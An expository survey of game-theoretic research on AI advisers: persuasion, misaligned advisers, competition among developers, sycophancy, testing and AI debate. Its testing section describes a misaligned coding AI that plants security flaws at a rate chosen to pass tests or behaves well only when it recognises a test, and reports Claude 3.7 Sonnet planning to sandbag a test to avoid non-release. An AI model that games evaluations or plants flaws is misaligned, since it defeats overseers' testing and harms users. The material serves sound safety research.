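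Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2025), in *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, study a receiver who has to learn the sender's signaling policy. After each decision she sees the true state, and she counts how often each state followed each message. The sender may do worse than if the receiver had known the policy from the start. Their upper bound on this loss shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds. The bound is larger when the policy uses many messages, or when its messages leave the receiver close to indifferent between her options.

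The prosecutor's best investigation is badly suited to such a receiver, because only half of the defendants it flags are guilty. If the judge learns the truth about 25 flagged defendants and convicts the next one only if most of them were guilty, she convicts half the time, and the conviction rate among all defendants is 30 per cent instead of 60. If the prosecutor flagged 20 innocent people of every 100 defendants instead of 30, then 60 per cent of flagged defendants would be guilty. The judge would convict a flagged defendant about 85 per cent of the time, which would raise the overall conviction rate to 42 per cent. A sender therefore has a reason to be more informative when people must learn its policy from experience.

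### Answers that users can check

For some questions, users do not need to know the policy. If an AI model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a proof-checking program can verify each step, regardless of who wrote it or why. The proof is verifiable evidence, like Milgrom's demonstrable products. Kovařík and colleagues therefore distinguish proofs and formal verification from testing, which uses examples of a system's behaviour to predict how it will behave.

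A missing proof is harder to interpret. A model that offers no proof that a program is secure may have failed to find one, or it may have found a flaw. Like the buyer in Dye's model, the user cannot tell which. She can run only programs that come with a proof, but she must also check that the theorem is the one she needs. A proof that a program always sorts a list correctly does not rule out that the program also sends the list to someone else.

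A user can only partly check computer code that comes without a proof, because the code may pass every test the user runs and still fail on other inputs. Advice about which job to take can hardly be checked at all. The same limit affects training, because a developer can penalise a model for refusing to answer, but can penalise a false answer only if someone can tell that it is false.

### What models say when they gain from exaggeration

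Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested how language models behave as senders in Crawford and Sobel's game. They gave each model a number between 0 and 1, the payoff rule and a bias, and asked for one message to the receiver. They tested four ordinary chat models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B) and four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3). The study used 200 numbers for each combination of model, bias and instructions, and collected 39,569 replies.

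The researchers measured informativeness by dividing the range into 20 equal parts and calculating how much of the uncertainty about the right part a message removes. A score of 1 means the message removes all of the uncertainty, and 0 means it removes none. The table leaves out Llama, which broke the format rules in 16 per cent of its replies.

| Bias | Most intervals possible in equilibrium | Informativeness in that equilibrium | Informativeness of the models' messages |
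|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models became less informative as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but they revealed far more than any equilibrium allows. They used precise rather than vague language, typically stating the true number plus their bias. With a bias of 0.12 and a true number of 0.50, for example, a model would say 0.62. When the bias was 0.01, the reports were within 0.002 of the true number plus the bias 99.5 per cent of the time. Telling the models to maximise their payoff, or that honesty mattered, made almost no difference.

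The slightly more sophisticated senders in Cai and Wang's experiment exaggerated in the same way. The benchmark's receiver was a statistical program fitted separately to each model's messages, so it corrected for the bias.

This choice of receiver affects what the results show about the models' disposition, because a program that has learned a sender's habit puts the sender in much the same position as a sender with commitment. Like the dealer, such a sender loses less by revealing everything than by being vague. As Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge, the models had nothing to gain from vagueness, so the benchmark does not show what they would do if vagueness benefited them. It also does not show that they are honest, because they reported numbers that were too high whenever they had a bias, and a user who did not know the bias would not know how much to subtract.

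Another test examined whether the models could play the equilibrium when told how many intervals it has, but not where the boundaries lie. Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20 to 64 per cent. The four chat models almost never did. In 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias, the hint increased the model's own loss.

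The reasoning models may have remembered the answer instead of working it out, since the formula for the boundaries is standard. To check this, the researchers gave the models an interval count that was too high by two, which no equilibrium allows. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the instruction and gave the true equilibrium intervals in 9 to 35 per cent of its messages. The other models did so in at most 2 per cent of theirs, and GPT-5.5 often produced labels such as "Interval 9" to fit the number it had been given. At least some models can therefore produce strategically vague messages, but none did so unprompted.

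The study also shows how a receiver can misread an informative sender. The original program treated "Interval 7" as the number 7 on the quality scale, and scored GPT-5.5 at 0.17 in a case where the corrected program gave 0.54. The researchers found the error by reading the messages directly.

In a different game, models lost by revealing too much. Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, had models play The Chameleon, in which every player but one knows a secret word. Each player says one word, and the group then votes on who the outsider is. The informed players win only if they identify the outsider and the outsider then fails to guess the secret word. In games with four players and 16 possible words, informed players using GPT-5 identified the outsider 64 per cent of the time but never won, because their clues gave the word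 away. They could have won 23 per cent of games by ignoring the secret word.

Telling the models to conceal more made little difference. When the researchers directly altered a model's internal representations, it concealed more and won more often. The openness of these 2025 models may therefore have reflected both a disposition to be open and poor judgement about what a clue reveals, and that judgement could improve in later models.

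### Persuasion experiments with language models

A model that reveals too much in an abstract game may still be persuasive. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had one model argue to another for each of 475 claims taken from collections of human debates. The receiver, Llama-3.1-8B, rated each claim from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). One message from DeepSeek-R1 raised the rating by 0.23 points on average, compared with 0.14 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.06 for GPT-4o. After three rounds, the gains were 1.27, 1.04 and 0.62, respectively.

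Cheng and You then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, to train a small model to persuade. Its gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points. It also became more persuasive to two receivers it had not trained with, so it had not only learned to exploit a weakness in one model. The receiver still mattered a great deal. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral-7B by 1.48 points, more than six times as far as it moved Llama.

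The researchers based their design on Bayesian persuasion, but that theory does not explain these gains. The sender's payoff rises by the same amount with each point on the scale, so it is much like the seller's average price, which no test can raise. If a receiver had accurate starting beliefs and knew that the sender would always argue for the claim, it should not move towards the claims on average. The gains therefore suggest that the receivers were too trusting or that their initial views were too negative. Ratings of 149 of the conversations by 45 people indicated that the direction and size of the receiver's change of view were usually reasonable. That supports using a model in place of a human receiver, but people can be too trusting as well.

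He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, tried to do without a prior commitment by having the persuader describe its own honesty. For example, a car dealer might say that if the car is bad, there is an 80 per cent chance that he is lying about it. If half of such cars are good and he always praises the good ones, a buyer who accepts that figure should raise the probability that the car is good from 50 to 56 per cent when he praises it.

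In 1,000 cases with models in both roles, the persuader succeeded 98 per cent of the time when it set out the calculation, 85 per cent when it made the same argument in everyday language, and 38 per cent when it used ordinary rhetoric. When both models had to work out the probabilities and payoffs from the story, the everyday-language argument succeeded 98 per cent of the time, the calculation 89 per cent, and rhetoric 74 per cent.

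These success rates are hard to justify in theory, because nothing forces the persuader to be as honest as it claims. A dealer who lies about every bad car can still claim to be honest 20 per cent of the time. The claim is cheap talk about a commitment, and a buyer who knows this should keep their estimate at 50 per cent.

Another test by He and colleagues suggests that much of a calculation's persuasive effect comes from its appearance. Among receivers briefed on Bayesian persuasion, correct calculations succeeded in 80 per cent of cases, calculations irrelevant to the decision in 75 per cent, and incorrect ones in 56 per cent, so the receivers did check the arithmetic to some extent. Twenty-five AI researchers who compared messages preferred the Bayesian ones 63 per cent of the time. Some said that calculations gave "a sense of authority", even when they had not fully checked the arithmetic.

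### How much can a misaligned adviser help?

In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) ask how much a user can learn from an AI whose aims differ from hers if she knows its reporting policy and updates her beliefs correctly. She has n yes-or-no questions and wants to answer as many as possible correctly. The AI knows all the answers and commits to the policy, but it wants her to say "yes" as often as possible.

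Let R be the average number of questions she gets right, S the average number to which she says "yes", and P the average number for which "yes" is correct. If the true answer to a question is "no", her reply is either correct or a "yes", but never both. If the true answer is "yes", it can be both. Adding up over all the questions gives

R + S ≤ n + P

The more often the AI gets her to say "yes", the lower the limit on her correct answers. The AI can always achieve a certain number of "yes" replies with a simple trick. It draws a second, random list of answers from the prior and shows her both lists without saying which is true. To her, each list is equally likely to be the true one. Wherever either list has a "yes", she puts its probability at one half or more and is willing to say "yes". Its best policy must do at least as well as this trick. If R₀ is the number she would get right without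 any advice, it follows that

R ≤ (n + R₀)/2

She can get at least half of the questions right on her own by choosing the more likely answer to each, so n is at most twice R₀. The AI's advice can therefore raise her score to at most 1.5 times R₀.

Suppose there are ten questions, each with a 30 per cent chance that the answer is "yes". Without advice, she would answer "no" to all of them and get seven right on average. An adviser that shared her aims would get her to ten, while a misaligned one could get her to at most 8.5. If the answers are independent of one another, she gains nothing from the misaligned adviser. It uses the prosecutor's method on each question, so she says "yes" to six of the ten on average but still gets only seven right.

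She can gain only if the answers are related, because a message that misleads her about one question may then reveal the answer to another. Yachbes and Tardos show that her gain is small when the answers are only slightly dependent. They also construct a six-question case where her score rises by a factor of 39/31, or about 1.26. The best possible general limit is therefore between 1.26 and 1.5.

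### Limiting what the adviser can influence

In Yachbes and Tardos's model, the user knows that the AI is misaligned, whereas the hospital in Fudenberg and Liang's *Friend or Foe* (2025) does not know whether its AI is trying to help or to do harm. The hospital chooses which facts about patients to give the AI. The AI reports how those facts relate to the need for treatment, and the hospital treats any group in which, according to the AI, at least half the patients need treatment. The payoff is 1 for treating a patient who needs it and −1 for treating one who does not.

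Suppose the hospital knows that 40 per cent of patients need a treatment. Without the AI it would treat nobody, for a payoff of 0. The hospital tells the AI about a trait that 40 per cent of patients have and 60 per cent lack. In the best case, the patients with the trait are exactly those who need treatment and the AI says so, for an average payoff of 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the same patients need treatment, but the AI reports that none of them do and that two-thirds of the others do. The hospital then treats the 60 per cent who do not need it and nobody who does, for an average payoff of −0.6.

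Checking the report against existing data does not reveal the lie, because two-thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, which matches what the hospital already knows.

The hospital can limit the harm by giving the AI a patient trait that picks out a smaller group. If slightly fewer than 20 per cent of patients have the trait, the group without it is too large for the AI to plausibly claim that half of them need treatment. The AI can then influence only the treatment of patients with the trait, and the hospital gains or loses at most 0.2. This halves the possible benefit and cuts the possible harm by two-thirds.

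Fudenberg and Liang show that the best compromises generally work this way, isolating rare groups of patients and pooling the rest. If fewer than a third of patients need treatment, the best-case gain and the worst-case loss grow at the same rate as the AI gets more influence. A hospital that gives the two cases fixed, unequal weights should then either trust the AI fully or give it no information. The worst case is extreme because it assumes that the AI knows everything, that its aims are the exact opposite of the hospital's, and that the facts happen to suit its lie. A misaligned adviser with a narrower aim, such as selling one company's drugs, would usually do less harm.

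### Testing an adviser that may recognise a test

A hospital would have less need for such limits if it could find out beforehand whether the AI is aligned. Kovařík and colleagues argue that testing may not reveal this if the AI behaves strategically. In their example, a company runs 1,000 tests on an AI that writes code and releases it only if it passes them all. People will then use it 10,000 times. There is a 50 per cent chance that the AI is misaligned, in which case it gains from planting security flaws in code that people use. The table applies Bayes' rule to three versions of the example.

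| Behaviour of a misaligned AI | Chance that it passes every test | Chance that an AI that passes is misaligned | Flaws it plants after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| It plants a flaw in 1% of tasks, whatever the situation | 0.004% | less than 1 in 20,000 | 100 |
| It cannot tell tests from real use and chooses the rate that suits it best | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| It can always tell tests from real use | 100% | 50% | up to 10,000 |

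The first row represents the usual argument that a dangerous AI would have failed at least one test. If the AI instead chooses how often to misbehave, it plants a flaw in about one task in 1,000. A lower rate would gain it little after release, and a higher rate would make it too likely to fail. Testing then catches some misaligned AIs and restrains the rest. With 10,000 tests, an AI that passed would plant only about one flaw. But if the AI can recognise tests, passing them is no evidence about whether it is misaligned.

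Kovařík and colleagues compare this last case to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced pollution. They also describe an early AI example, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet was given a biology test and documentation saying that a high score would prevent its release. The model planned to give some wrong answers, then reasoned that the situation was probably a test of its ethics and submitted correct ones.

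Even a few clear signs that an AI is in real use rather than being tested can undermine testing. If the AI will probably see one after its release, it can behave well until then, and more tests will not expose it. Testers must also be able to recognise harm, since a subtle flaw may look like an honest mistake.

These results also matter for the choice between cheap talk and commitment. Fixed weights can contain a rule to answer one way in tests and another in real use. A user who tests a model on questions with known answers would then learn only how it behaves when someone can check.

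### Can an adviser change how people reason?

Nearly all these models assume that a message affects people only through the information it carries, which they process by Bayes' rule. An AI adviser might instead flatter a user, frighten her or wear her down until she no longer weighs evidence properly. This is a serious objection, because listening could then leave her worse off. A Bayesian receiver who knows the sender's policy cannot, on average, make worse decisions by listening, which is why the user in Yachbes and Tardos's model never does worse than R₀, but this guarantee doesn't hold without Bayesian updating. In the paper by He and colleagues, calculations that gave receivers no information relevant to the decision still persuaded them.

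Real cases also suggest that the danger goes beyond selective information. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and he cut ties with his family. He came to suspect that the chatbot was telling him what he wanted to hear, but his delusions continued. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations with chatbots made people confident in outlandish beliefs.

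Chandra and colleagues show that a chatbot can mislead people without damaging their reasoning. In their simulation, a user states an opinion and the chatbot finds two facts, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth. An impartial chatbot mentions one at random. A sycophantic chatbot, which tries to please the user, mentions a fact that supports her opinion if it has one. When her opinion is wrong, the impartial chatbot's fact supports it 40 per cent of the time, while the sycophantic chatbot's fact supports it 64 per cent of the time.

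A user who thinks the chatbot is impartial multiplies the odds that her opinion is right by 1.5 after each supporting fact and divides them by 1.5 after each opposing one. Starting from even odds, she becomes more than 99 per cent sure once she has heard twelve more supporting facts than opposing ones. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, such users became 99 per cent sure of a falsehood significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot.

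Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and estimated how often from its replies, were fooled much less often. But a chatbot that only selected true facts misled them more than one that could also invent facts, because selection is harder to detect. The remaining risk to these users is small. If their initial beliefs about the chatbot are right on average, then when they become 99 per cent sure, they are wrong at most about one time in 100. Chandra and colleagues reply that with a billion people using chatbots, even a small increase in delusions could affect many of them.

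The objection applies less to safeguards that do not depend on a user's judgement during the conversation. Flattery does not change a proof checker's result, and the hospital's limit applies however convincing the AI's report is. Users can also decide in advance which choices to make without the AI and which claims to accept only with proof, although a persuasive adviser may talk them out of these rules.

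## Several AI advisers: competition and debate

In Yachbes and Tardos's model, a single misaligned adviser does not help a user whose questions are independent. But in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina and colleagues prove that a user with several advisers can do almost as well as with one perfectly aligned adviser, even if all of them are badly misaligned. The main condition is that some weighted mix of the advisers' payoffs is close to the user's own.

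### Biases that cancel

Suppose a doctor chooses between drugs A and B and consults two AI models, one from each drug's maker. Her payoff is 1 if she prescribes the right drug for the patient and 0 if she prescribes the wrong one. Each model gets the same payoff as the doctor, plus 2 if she prescribes its maker's drug.

| Patient needs | Doctor prescribes | Doctor's payoff | Model A's payoff | Model B's payoff | Average of the two models |
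|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| A | B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Each model prefers its maker's drug for every patient. But the average of their payoffs is always the doctor's payoff plus 1, and adding a constant changes nobody's preferences. In general, the condition requires weights wᵢ that are not negative and add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

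|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action a and state y. Here u is the user's payoff, Uᵢ is the payoff of model i, and ε is the largest error in the match. In the drug example, ε is 0.

Suppose 40 per cent of patients need drug A. If neither model reveals anything, the doctor prescribes B to everyone and is right 60 per cent of the time. Model B's average payoff is then 2.6 per patient, and model A's is only 0.6. If the maker of A instead releases a model the doctor knows is honest, model A's average payoff rises to 1.8, so it is not an equilibrium for both models to reveal nothing.

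The general proof works the same way. If any one developer switched to an honest model, the doctor would prescribe the right drug. In equilibrium no developer gains by switching, so the weighted mix of their payoffs would be no higher if she prescribed the right drug. The mix rises and falls with the doctor's payoff, so her payoff would be no higher either, and she is already doing as well as she can. When the match is imperfect, she falls short of her best possible payoff by at most 2ε.

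Asking several models is not enough if their developers ignore one another. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who earns 2 for a right verdict and 1 for a wrong one, when two-thirds of defendants are guilty. A prosecutor who thinks he is her only source says nothing, because she would convict everyone anyway. A defence lawyer who thinks the same gets all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones acquitted. The judge averages 5/3, the same as if she had convicted everyone without hearing either lawyer, rather than the 2 she would earn if every verdict were right.

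### A bias that every model shares

Suppose a user decides, task by task, whether to do the work herself or hand it to an AI system. The right choice is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0. Every developer values the right choice as she does, but also gets a bonus of 2 whenever she uses AI, no matter whose. Any weighted average of the developers' payoffs therefore equals each developer's own payoff. Subtracting a constant does not recover her payoff, because the bonus applies to only one of her options. Scaling the weights up or down does not help either, because using AI still gives the higher payoff for every task.

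If AI is the better choice for 30 tasks in every 100, the developers can use the prosecutor's method. One model recommends AI for those 30 tasks and for 30 others that the user should do herself, and the other models provide no further information. The user follows the advice and is no better off than if she had done everything herself. No developer gains by being more honest, and adding developers with the same bias would help her no more than adding cement suppliers helped the judge in the dam case.

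There is also an equilibrium in which every model is honest, because no developer can hide what at least two others reveal. But Collina and colleagues' guarantee must hold in every equilibrium, so it still fails when the developers share a bias. In this example, all the developers prefer the equilibrium that leaves the user no better off.

More competitors dilute each firm's bias towards its own product but not a bias towards the whole industry's products, so a developer that profits only from its own product is less of a problem. Suppose the doctor can also prescribe nothing. The average payoff of the two drug makers' models then includes a bonus of 1 for either drug and none for prescribing nothing, so the mix favours medication. With ten makers, each promoting its own drug, the average bonus for each drug is only 0.2.

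Developers may also try to align their models with the user and fall short. If their errors are independent and average zero, a weighted average of enough models' payoffs will be close to the user's. With ten possible actions and ten states, Collina and colleagues' formula shows that 415 models are enough for a 95 per cent chance that the unweighted average is within 0.1 of the user's payoff for every combination of action and state, on a scale from 0 to 1. Real developers often train on similar data with similar methods, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Adding more models does not remove an error they all share.

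### What the user has to know

Collina and colleagues prove three main theorems. All three assume that the mix condition holds, that developers commit to how their models will answer, and that the developers reach an equilibrium. The theorems differ mainly in what the user does.

In the simplest version, she consults every model, knows each one's policy and draws the right conclusions from what they tell her. The theorem also requires that a perfectly aligned model could tell her which action is best. Her payoff in every equilibrium is then at most 2ε below what she would get with the aligned model.

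A second theorem allows her to be less calculating. She honestly reports how good each action looks after every round of conversation, then usually picks the one that looks best. But the theorem requires her information and the models' to overlap, so that having one makes the other less useful. The guarantee is of little use for conversations of ordinary length. With two actions and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula requires about 120 trillion rounds to bring one of its error terms down to 0.1. Real conversations may settle far sooner, but the theorem does not prove this.

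The third theorem drops the assumptions about information. The user evaluates how well she would do with each model and then uses only the best one, as a hospital might sign a contract with one supplier after a trial period. A developer that dislikes what she is doing can get her to choose its model by releasing the one an aligned developer would have released.

In all three cases, the user must know each model's policy or be able to evaluate it. The maker of drug A gained from making its model honest only because the doctor knew about the change. If she could not tell, her prescriptions would stay the same and the maker would have no reason to change the model. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would therefore undermine competition as well as testing.

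### Do the models' differences cancel in practice?

Collina and colleagues looked for such mixes in three sets of data. For ethical judgements, GPT-4.1-mini represented the user and scored 1,000 scenarios from 0 (wrong) to 100 (right). It then rescored them under 100 reworded versions of its instructions, which stood in for 100 imperfectly aligned models. The best mix's mean squared error was about 52 per cent lower than the best single version's. For films, the target was real viewers' average rating, and the best mix with weights adding up to 1 reduced the error by about 71 per cent. On American opinion polls, mixes of nine language models' answers matched individual respondents better than any single model did.

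A simple average of the film ratings did worse than the best single version, so a user should not just average the advice she gets. The theorems don't require her to, because they require only that the weights exist.

The results suggest that differences of opinion between models partly cancel. The experiment did not test whether developers' commercial interests also cancel, because the 100 versions differed only in their instructions. Film ratings would not reveal a shared bias towards using more AI. The researchers also measured the average error of each mix, whereas the theorems depend on the largest error.

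They separately computed equilibria for three small tables of payoffs with five or six developers, in the version where the user picks one model. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and adding a second developer usually helped her considerably. But the developers in this simulation were optimising programs, and AI agents may respond to incentives less predictably. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same language model trade with each other. When the agents saw each other's exact valuations instead of only a ranking, GPT-6 Sol's gains fell from 98 to 91 per cent of the maximum, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 72 to 86 per cent.

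### One model for everyone, or one for each user

Different users want different things from the same models. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether competition can still protect all of them. They find that it helps if developers can give each user a different model.

This example simplifies one of theirs. Two clients each face a question with 100 equally likely answers. A client gets 1 for answering correctly and 0.05 for giving up, so without help both give up. Developer 1 earns 1 if client 1 answers correctly and 2 if client 2 gives up. Developer 2 earns 1 if client 2 answers correctly and 2 if client 1 gives up.

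If each developer must offer both clients the same model, there is an equilibrium in which neither model reveals anything. Each developer then earns 2, and would earn only 1 by switching to an honest model. If developers can personalise their models for each client, developer 1 gains by telling client 1 the answer, and developer 2 gains by telling client 2. Both clients then learn the right answer, and each developer earns 1.

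With personalised models, if the mix condition holds for each user separately, every user gets nearly what an aligned model could give her from the information that all the developers share. These users keep that guarantee even if new users arrive whose preferences break the condition, but when everyone uses a single model, one such newcomer can remove it. Protecting users of a single model requires a stronger condition, under which some developers' payoffs are themselves mixes of their users' payoffs. When the researchers treated demographic groups in the opinion polls as users, the stronger condition fitted less well, with errors 30 to 40 per cent larger. Among political groups, people who called themselves very conservative were the hardest to match.

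Personalisation makes it harder for users to meet the theorem's main requirement. Each user must know the policy of the version she gets, and other people's tests and reviews may describe a different version.

### Can developers find an equilibrium?

Even a perfectly rational developer may be unable to work out its best policy. Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Sender Persuasion*, proved that finding one sender's best response to the others is NP-hard even with only two senders, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The problem is hard because each message from a rival leaves the receiver with a different belief, so the sender must design one policy for what amounts to many receivers. Finding an equilibrium is also hard in general (PPAD-hard).

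Full revelation is an easy equilibrium to find if the receiver has a single best action in every state and the senders have enough different messages. But there may be other equilibria that the senders prefer. Hossain and colleagues used a neural network to find policies that no sender could improve by a small change. Senders typically did much better under these policies than under full revelation.

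Collina and colleagues' proof relies on a developer making a large change, from a biased model to an honest one. A developer that adjusts its model in small steps might never discover that this change would benefit it. Still, hardness results describe worst cases. In Collina and colleagues' small simulations, developers who took turns making changes that benefited them did reach an equilibrium.

### Debate as a game between senders

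Developers in a market may have opposing or shared interests. AI debate deliberately gives the agents opposing interests. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue before a human judge. Each agent gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and the researchers say this claim needs testing for each kind of question.

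Suppose one agent gives a false figure for the number of primes below a million. Its opponent asks for separate figures for the upper and lower halves of the range. If these add up to the false total, at least one of them must be false, and the opponent says which. The agents then split that half in the same way. After about 20 steps they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

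Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory. A judge who can only check a finished solution can settle problems in the class NP. The same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE by watching a debate. PSPACE is thought to be much larger than NP and contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem assumes that both agents play perfectly and that the judge follows a fixed, reliable procedure.

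In a small experiment, two agents debated which digit an image showed, and the judge was a program given only a few of the image's pixels. When the judge received six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. The agents chose which pixels to reveal but could not lie about them, so their evidence was selected but verifiable.

Perfect play may require more computing power than any real agent has. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras give conditions under which the agent arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even with limited computing time. According to Collina and colleagues, this paper and a 2025 follow-up examine which problems allow an honest agent to win while the judge consults a human only a limited number of times. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026)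 shows that, for any problem that debate can settle, the number of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

Training may fail to find a winning honest strategy even when one exists, as *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out. The theorems also define correctness by the human's judgements, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), so they offer no protection against mistakes in those judgements. The same paper summarises experiments in which human and AI judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

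Small changes to the rules of a debate can reverse the result. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) studies agents who take turns choosing between a true and a false answer, each having heard the earlier answers. Each agent mainly wants to be the one the human picks, but slightly prefers the human to be wrong. The human picks the better-supported answer, and the truth wins ties because it is slightly easier to argue for.

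With two agents, both tell the truth, because a lone liar would lose the tie. With three, all of them lie. If the first two disagreed, the third would decide the outcome and share the win with one other agent either way, so its slight preference for error would lead it to lie. The first two expect this, so they lie too. Larger even-numbered groups also tell the truth, and larger odd-numbered groups lie. The model assumes a naive human who ignores how the agents chose their evidence, so the result serves more as a warning about design than as a forecast.

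In Collina and colleagues' market, each developer cares about what the user does, and the mix of developers' interests has to match hers. Debate does not meet this condition. Two debaters care only about winning, so the average of their payoffs is the same whoever wins and does not depend on what is good for the user. Honesty in debate therefore has to come from the judge's ability to recognise a successful refutation.

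Debate could therefore help when every developer has the same bias. If all models are biased towards more use of AI, someone could train one of them to argue that the user should do the task herself, and reward it only for winning. But the training would have to make winning outweigh the bias the model shares with its opponent. Someone must also set up the debate and choose the rewards, and a developer that profits whenever people use AI has little reason to do so.
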